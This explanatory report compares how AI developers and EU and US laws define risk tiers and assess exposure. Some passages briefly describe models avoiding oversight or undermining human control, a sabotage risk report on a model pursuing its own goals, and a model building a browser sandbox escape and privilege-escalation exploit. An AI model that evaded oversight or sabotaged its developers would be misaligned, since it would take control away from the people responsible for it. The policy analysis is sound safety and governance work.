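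Expected harm combines probability and severity, so this wording describes a risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies Google's cyber threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based. It concludes that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

For example, suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended company networks, but defenders use the same model to fix most of the flaws before attackers find them. The model meets OpenAI's description of High because it can automate such attacks. Under Google's wording, an assessor would also have to decide whether attacks would do more damage overall than they would without generative AI.

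In practice, the two companies' methods are closer than their wording suggests. Google defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm, and it checks for them mainly with capability tests. At this stage, it assesses what the model could contribute to without safeguards, which it calls "inherent risk". Only if the model reaches the level does Google assess the residual risk. It can then consider:

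- how well the safeguards work and how likely people are to get around them
- the size of the deployment, since a small private one may carry much less risk than a public one
- what other companies' public models can do, and how well those companies protect them
- how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and how severe the results were

This second list contains most of what an assessor would need to know about exposure. The threshold does not specify how many people would have the model or how much additional harm is enough to meet it, so an assessor has to presume some level of access, much as EU regulators presume contact with a chemical under the generic risk approach. Google's cyber level is probably best described as a hazard-based tier whose definition refers to risk.

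Developers can occasionally consider exposure before capability. Google may skip the capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the capability level. It also requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because it believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to control misuse by its own staff.

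A model reaches Google's first threshold for AI research if people have already used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically. A test of the model alone could not establish this, because the speedup depends on how researchers use the model and what they achieve with it.

The comparison with other companies' models is the most debatable item on the list. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, one more such model may add little risk, and Google can take that into account. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold partly to prevent this.

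### Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA

Anthropic's thresholds are also based on capability. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. "Significantly help" implies a comparison with what these people could do without the model, but Anthropic doesn't specify a dated baseline, as OpenAI does.

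Anthropic has had to revise some of this wording. In the policy's version log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it changed the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", which suggests that the old wording had not matched the danger well. A month earlier, it had clarified its threshold for AI research, which concerned models that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities would advance twice as fast, as Anthropic intended, or that researchers would be twice as productive. Since researchers also need computing power, doubling their productivity might speed up progress by much less, so a model could have met the threshold on the second reading and fallen well short on the first.

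Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could cause them. A model is "high risk" if it would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario but not enough to make it possible. It is "critical risk" if it would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The word "uniquely" includes a baseline in the definition, because a model does not qualify if people could do the same thing without it. The critical tier also depends on exposure, since Meta might be able to mitigate a risk in a closed release that it could not mitigate in an open one.

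NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* is the closest of the five to a risk-based scheme. It defines risk by how likely an event is, how severe it would be, and how well people could detect or control it. These factors resemble the car industry's ratings for exposure, severity and controllability, possibly because NVIDIA also sells computers for automated cars. NVIDIA first screens a system based on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts, so the same model can receive different scores in different products.

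NVIDIA's method works best for a system with a known purpose. A developer that sells general access to a model has no single intended use to score, and has few past cases for estimating the likelihood of an unprecedented attack. A low likelihood score may therefore reflect a lack of data.

| Developer | What triggers the tier | Baseline | Where exposure enters | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
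| Anthropic | Ability to help make weapons or greatly speed up AI research | Implied, with no date | Mainly in a separate report on risk | Safeguards, some of which Anthropic only recommends to the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Specific dangerous abilities | 2021 tools for biology; none for cybersecurity | When OpenAI judges the safeguards | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development |
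| Google | Ability to cause additional expected harm | A world without generative AI | Mostly in the residual risk assessment | Security measures and a review before release |
| Meta | Help with a catastrophic scenario | What people could do without the model | In the definition of the top tier | High: no release until Meta reduces the risk. Critical: development stops |
| NVIDIA | A score that reflects likelihood, severity and control | None in the score | In the score, through the intended use | More detailed assessment and more senior approval |

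### Classifying a model as a precaution

A developer sometimes places a model in a tier because it cannot rule out that the model belongs there. This precautionary classification reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer acts as if the model has the relevant capability until tests show that it does not.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold now called CB-1. These safeguards were the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail. In one small trial, people with access to the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to the threshold to dismiss. But the trial scored only written plans, so it could not show how many of the participants would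 have succeeded in a laboratory.

OpenAI defined High capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025, it similarly treated GPT-5 as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. Anyone who read only the tier would have thought that OpenAI had found such evidence.

Precaution is easiest to defend when the missing evidence would take long to collect and a mistake could be irreversible. Both conditions apply to biological weapons, since a proper laboratory trial takes months and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. Unnecessary safeguards can also do harm, for example when a model refuses to help a vaccine researcher, but the developer can relax them later.

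#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI replaced a precautionary classification of GPT-6 Astra with a confirmed one in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI tightened security and monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

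OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did meet it. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. The flaws were in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws in V8 that nobody had reported.

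Experts also directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, much stronger than a quiz score. But the threshold requires the model to succeed against "many" critical systems, with flaws of all severity levels and no human intervention. The examples in the announcement concern browsers and one operating system, so even for a confirmed classification, OpenAI had to judge whether success there would carry over to other targets.

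Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model at the Critical level and the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI could release a model at that level because the tier describes the hazard, and the company had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

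One measure of those safeguards is how often a model refuses harmful requests that testers have disguised. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would not necessarily stop 91.5% of attackers, because they can reword a refused request. OpenAI also uses separate programs to screen requests and monitors suspicious accounts.

The tier does not reflect any of these safeguards. This makes it useful to security staff, who need to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, but less useful to a member of the public who wants to know how dangerous the product is.

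#### Taking precautions without assigning the tier

A developer can also take a higher tier's precautions while leaving the model in the lower tier. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

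Anthropic's approach has an advantage over OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 because the classification still directly reflects what the company believes. The disadvantage is that the extra report depended on a separate promise Anthropic made when releasing an earlier model, not on the threshold.

Google includes precaution in the definition of its lowest misalignment level. A model reaches that level if it is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google therefore does not have to choose between a confirmed and a precautionary classification.

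### Two cybersecurity models in April 2026

A model's tier is a poor guide to who can use it, as two releases in April 2026 show. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and released it to paying ChatGPT users. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public without assigning it to any cybersecurity tier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The similar results suggest that the models' different tiers did not come from a large difference in ability.

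Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold. An earlier version of its policy had listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger, but Anthropic said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3, in February 2026, and the next three updates, through May, do not mention restoring it.

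Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, though it stated that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. It gave the model to selected companies and organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (Anthropic, 2026).

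The model without a tier therefore had the tighter control on exposure. Ranking the two models by their official classifications would suggest that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous, but the test results slightly favor the opposite conclusion. Tiers from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same thresholds.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model without a threshold does not show that thresholds matter less than good judgement. Nothing in its policy obliged it to restrict the model, and nothing would oblige it to restrict the next one if a competitor were about to release something similar. The April update to the policy clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this freedom does not oblige it to pause.

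### Should developers use risk thresholds instead?

Developers could avoid some of these problems by deciding how much risk is too much and measuring models against that limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examine this option in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

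Other dangerous industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds address the harm people care about. A company could use them to compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide that a profitable model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready. Because the threshold does not specify safeguards, the company can replace its safeguards as better ones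 become available.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Engineers can test aircraft parts for thousands of hours and study past crashes, but there is no comparable record of terrorists using AI to make a pandemic virus. A company that can no longer adjust its own limit might also produce artificially low estimates to stay under it, as a car developer can with exposure ratings.

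Setting the limit also means making moral decisions about how to weigh a model's benefits against possible deaths, how much a company should spend to reduce a risk, and how cautious to be when all the figures are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions.

#### Using risk to set capability thresholds

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends a compromise. A company should first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, they can play a more direct part in those decisions.

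The second step requires a model of how a capability leads to harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company accepts an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If 100 people a year would attempt such an attack with the AI model's help, the AI model can raise each person's chance of success by at most about 1 in a million. If the company lets only vetted scientists use the AI model and expects one attempt a year, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, so the same risk threshold gives a capability threshold 100 times looser.

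Any capability threshold derived this way depends on an assumption about exposure, even if its wording mentions only what the model can do. A company that changes the terms of access should therefore recalculate the threshold. The example also shows why developers don't simply test for risk, since a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a one-in-a-million difference in their chance of success.

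Companies have only partly followed this advice. OpenAI defines how severe a harm must be to count but does not set a maximum probability for it. Google refers to expected harm and to an "acceptable level" of residual risk but gives no figure for either in its criteria.

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the second step for the whole industry. They could calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, but only by choosing many of the inputs themselves. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. The advice of Koessler and colleagues is therefore hardest to follow for biological weapons, the danger that first led companies to tighten their safeguards.

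#### A threshold further from harm

In its most recent proposal, from December 2026, OpenAI by contrast suggested that AI developers agree on shared capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests.

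Perplexity indicates general ability and is not specific to any type of harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values because they come from internal code.

The proposal resembles using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but a useful early filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Perplexity could serve the same purpose, and it may reflect a model's ability better than compute does. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easily someone could use them to cause harm, because one might refuse dangerous requests or have few users.

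### Why Anthropic added Risk Reports

Anthropic stopped relying so heavily on thresholds when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model is clearly near a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has crossed it.

Anthropic's models, for example, now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because someone who knows the theory may still fail at the laboratory work.

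Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus, with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without completed the core steps, so the trial found no overall benefit, although the AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks. Developers had released more capable models by the time the results were ready, and Anthropic considers the evidence ambiguous.

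The ambiguity also made the thresholds less useful politically. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one would persuade governments and competitors to act, but announcing that a model might have reached one was much less persuasive. Anthropic also said it rewrote the framework because the political climate had turned against regulation and because a single company could not implement some of the safeguards planned for more capable models.

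Risk Reports are one of the main additions to the rewritten policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because of the ambiguity. It also added the reports because in 2025 it had written a similar document about its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and had found it useful both within the company and for explaining the risks to the public.

Anthropic planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models' capabilities, how people or the models themselves might cause harm, and the safeguards in use, then assesses the overall risk. Capability is only one part of that assessment, so two equally capable models can pose different risks if Anthropic offers them to different users or protects them differently. A report can also describe a result as uncertain, whereas a threshold requires a yes-or-no judgment.

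The drawback is that a report commits the company to less. The old policy required a particular set of safeguards for any model that reached a threshold. The new version separates the measures that Anthropic intends to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must explain any gap between the two, but it can publish the explanation and proceed. Koessler and colleagues' warning about motivated reasoning applies here, because a company can more easily judge its overall risk acceptable if it has not set a limit in advance.

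Outside review could reduce this problem. The policy requires independent experts to examine the reports in some circumstances, with access to most or all of what Anthropic removes from the public version. When Anthropic announced the rule, none of its models yet required such a review. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

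OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews that the company has since added for research, use by its own staff and public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". A model can therefore pass the review for research on isolated computers but fail the one for public release, even though its capabilities and tier are the same. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

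## What do the tiers in AI law measure?

AI developers can rewrite the thresholds they set for themselves, but they can't change the tiers that legislators in the EU and several US states have set. Most of these legal tiers don't measure capability directly. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by their intended use, and general-purpose models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. California and New York define the disasters they want to prevent by death toll or cost, but they also use training compute to decide which developers must comply.

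### The four levels of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, presents the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a company can usually find its system's level without estimating either.

The top tier bans nine practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. The bans mostly depend on use and setting. Software that reads emotions from faces is illegal in an office, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but only high-risk when used on customers in a shop. It misreads faces equally often in both places, but employees can't easily refuse to be watched. Legislators therefore considered exposure when they wrote the rule, and nobody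 has to estimate it again for each system. A few bans do require a judgement about risk. The ban on manipulation, for instance, applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (and separate from the Omnibus VI package on chemicals), added the ninth ban. The ban covers AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and applies from 2 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company can break it without having designed its system for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable result, users can reproduce them without much technical work, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This ban is closer to a developer's capability threshold than the other eight, because it depends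 on what the system can produce and what safeguards it has.

The third level covers systems that might deceive people. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes need a label, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. A chatbot that interviews job applicants has this duty and is also high-risk, so "limited risk" describes a type of duty more than a level of danger. The bottom level covers all systems whose uses legislators didn't list, and nobody has to check that their risk is minimal.

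### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways, the first of which is through existing product law. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that learns which floor a lift should wait on probably wouldn't count, but software that controls the doors would.

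An AI system can also be classified as high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stated that the "only relevant determinant" for applying the list is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Having a person check every output doesn't change the classification, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. The classification also doesn't depend on whether anyone has started using the system.

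The number of people affected therefore doesn't change a tool's tier. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1% of applicants will wrongly reject one person every two years at a firm with 50 applicants a year, and 20,000 people a year at a job platform with 2 million. The tool is high-risk in both cases, and the same basic duties apply.

Exposure matters more when the Commission changes the list of high-risk uses. Article 7, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, allows the Commission to add a use only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider how widely people use such systems, how many people they could harm, whether those people can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome.

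This resembles the generic risk approach to chemicals, in which regulators presume exposure for a whole class. But an assessor can infer more about exposure from a class of uses than from a class of carcinogens, because a carcinogen could be in a sealed reactor or a lipstick, while a recruitment tool always affects people looking for work. Annex III is best described as a set of use-based tiers with a presumed level of risk.

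The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some years, the makers of two equally risky hiring tools could therefore have different duties because one tool went on sale a month earlier.

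### The way out of the list

Article 6(3) says that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This sounds like an invitation to assess the risk, but the article goes on to say when the exemption applies. The system must be intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
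- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely performance at work.

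In its draft, the European Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test, with no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. A tool that meets any one of them avoids the high-risk level even if some risk remains, and a company can't avoid that level by proving that its tool rarely makes mistakes.

The company judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to record its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the database entry for exempt systems, but lawmakers kept it. National authorities can ask for the records, reclassify the system, and fine a company that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A company also can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats parts that work together on a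 decision as one system, including AI agents that coordinate with each other.

#### A CV-sorting tool

Consider a company that sells software for handling CVs. It first has to ask whether the software's intended purpose includes recruiting or selecting people, which is on the list. If so, it asks whether the software profiles anyone. If not, it asks whether one of the four conditions applies. The answers depend on small differences in what the software does, as examples in the Commission's draft show:

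| What the software does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helps applicants rewrite their own CVs | Not on the list | Applicants control it, outside the selection process |
| Turns incoming CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without affecting who gets the job |
| Checks applicants' bar membership against a register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Scores applicants and shows recruiters the top five | High-risk | It evaluates people and influences the choice |
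| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymous records | Exempt | It finds patterns in finished decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |

The scoring tool stays high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they will probably start with the five names it gives them. It would also stay high-risk if the company added a disclaimer that customers must not use the scores for hiring but advertised the product to recruiters.

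The database tool shows the weakness of exempting software based only on its intended task. If the tool misread 1% of the CVs on the platform with 2 million applicants, recruiters' searches could miss 20,000 people, as many as the scoring tool wrongly rejected. It would still be exempt, because the conditions don't cover how often software fails. The draft also seems inconsistent about which condition applies, since it calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

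The Commission was supposed to publish final guidelines by 2 February 2026. Legal 500 reported that the Commission had still not adopted them by 20 November, so some of these answers could change.

### Exposure after classification

Most of the risk assessment the Act requires happens after a system is assigned a tier. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate the risks from the system's intended use and from foreseeable misuse. Article 27 also requires some of the organisations that use these systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Ferrigno and colleagues describe this second assessment as covering how long and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it will affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. An exposure assessor asks much the same questions about a solvent.

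Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to sort CVs for its own vacancies usually doesn't have to do the assessment, even though it knows how many people apply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had published a draft template for these assessments and was taking comments until 15 January 2027.

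### Is the Act truly risk-based?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He supports risk-based regulation but objects that legislators used broad, fixed categories with little empirical evidence and did not weigh the risks of AI systems against their benefits.

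The complaint about benefits is only partly fair, because Article 7 tells the Commission to consider them when it changes the list. But a company classifying its own system cannot count them, so a hiring tool that discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces is still high-risk. Ebers also thought the EU could correct many of the Act's faults through guidelines and other implementing measures. However, the draft guidelines so far do the opposite for the high-risk list by ruling out a separate risk assessment.

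Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a method for that assessment in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) and a follow-up paper. They adapted a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. An assessor would describe a realistic scenario and judge the hazard, the exposure, the vulnerability of the people exposed, and the response, meaning what people do to reduce the harm.

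For the scoring tool, the hazard might be that it ranks disabled applicants too low. Exposure would depend on how many of them apply through it. They would be more vulnerable if most local employers used the same tool, because they could then get a bad score on one application after another. The response could include a recruiter rereading a sample of the rejected CVs. An assessor could give the tool a lower risk rating for a small firm that rereads every rejected CV than for a platform that rereads none, but the Act puts both in the same tier.

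However, the company selling the tool may not know any of this. It has to classify the tool before it has customers, and it has a financial reason to assume they will be careful. There are also few records of people wrongly rejected by software, whereas climate scientists can consult long records of floods and heatwaves. A fixed list is cruder, but a small company can apply it without hiring an expert, and it leaves less room for convenient assumptions. The climate scientists' method may therefore suit the assessments made after classification better than classification itself.

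### Compute and reach in the EU's rules for models

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single intended use, so legislators needed another test. Article 51 of the Act places a model in the stricter of two tiers, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

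A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the line.

The presumption is based on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. It doesn't account for exposure, and a developer can cross the compute threshold during training, before the model has any users. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the developer can then try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. If the rebuttal fails,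 the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in this tier, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance in tests. The other two concern its reach. One is its impact on the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The other is its number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure.

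Reach is the tier's closest measure of exposure, but it is rough because it counts users regardless of what they do with the model. Ten thousand accountants summarising invoices add more to the count than one criminal gang. The count may also miss the widest kind of release, because people who download a model's weights and run it on their own computers don't have to register with its developer.

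#### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code gives more weight to exposure than the tier does. Its list of possible sources of risk includes how the developer releases the model, how many businesses and end users the model has, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and how many malicious actors might use it, with what skills and motives. The list also includes the vulnerability of particular groups. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they can use words instead of numbers. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users at first and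 widening access as evidence comes in.

When signatories set their own risk tiers, however, the Code requires them to define the tiers by capability. Risk estimates are optional. Developers can thus largely keep the capability thresholds they were already using.

Much of this depends on what developers report about themselves. Uuk described an open letter from November 2026 in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including claims about how much compute they had used.

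### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

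This comes closer to a risk threshold than anything in the EU's Annex III, but the law quantifies only severity, not probability. A 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance could both be "material", depending on who is judging.

The definition also doesn't determine which developers the law covers. According to Maldonado, California regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California.

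New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally also set a minimum compute cost of $100 million for the models it covered, and it included smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois has passed a matching law, and a draft bill in Congress uses the same definition.

Revenue is a rough guide to how much compliance work a company can afford, and perhaps to how many customers it has, but it measures neither hazard nor exposure. A start-up with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as a large company's and still not have to publish a full safety framework.

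California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how they manage the risk from using models internally. The law selects these developers by compute and revenue, but leaves them to set their own capability thresholds.

### Is training compute a fair test?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues against compute thresholds. Cohere sells AI models to businesses, so it has a stake in how they are regulated. It argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, since better data and training methods can make a small model outperform a large one, and that capability alone doesn't determine risk. A threshold could also encourage developers to stay just under it without making their models any safer.

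In one of Cohere's examples, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, which was only about fivefold by the rule of thumb above, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about four times as much text. Still, a model released seven months later performed better with about a fifth of the compute, which is a serious problem for a threshold that stays fixed for years.

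*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, replies that compute was only meant to select models for testing, and that regulators should restrict only the ones that prove dangerous. If developers released 1,000 new models a year and fully testing each one cost $1 million, testing them all would cost $1 billion. A threshold that selected 20 of them would cut this to $20 million, and companies that can afford to train such large models can also afford the tests. Compute also has an advantage over reach because developers know it before release, whereas regulators can count a model's users only after those users have been exposed.

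The reply answers the objection that large models may be harmless, since a harmless model would pass its tests. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would have to test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations but could beat many leading models at coding. Models like this do better when given more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Regulators also have no obvious answer about what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs that developers restart or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

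More models are also crossing the compute threshold. When the US government first used 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission can raise the EU's threshold without a new law, but California requires only a yearly review. Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal agency would keep up to date. Someone would then have to test models to find out which ones the law covers, and the reason for using compute was to avoid that testing.

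Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate instead of which models, for example by how much each company spends on AI research a year. That would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI made it, and developers couldn't avoid the rules by shrinking a model. But it would miss a small company that cheaply retrains a powerful open-weight model for a dangerous purpose.

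## How can exposure to an AI model be assessed?

If a chatbot's answers might harm the person reading them, an assessor can measure exposure by counting the risky conversations. If someone might use the model to attack other people, the assessor has to estimate how easily attackers can get access to the model and how many victims they can then reach. A count of registered users, like the one in the EU's AI Act, doesn't show who could be hurt by a model.

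### When the users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

The figure measures exposure and does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 1 in 20 American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. The hazard is that the chatbot answers them badly. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and judged 91% of an updated version's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version.

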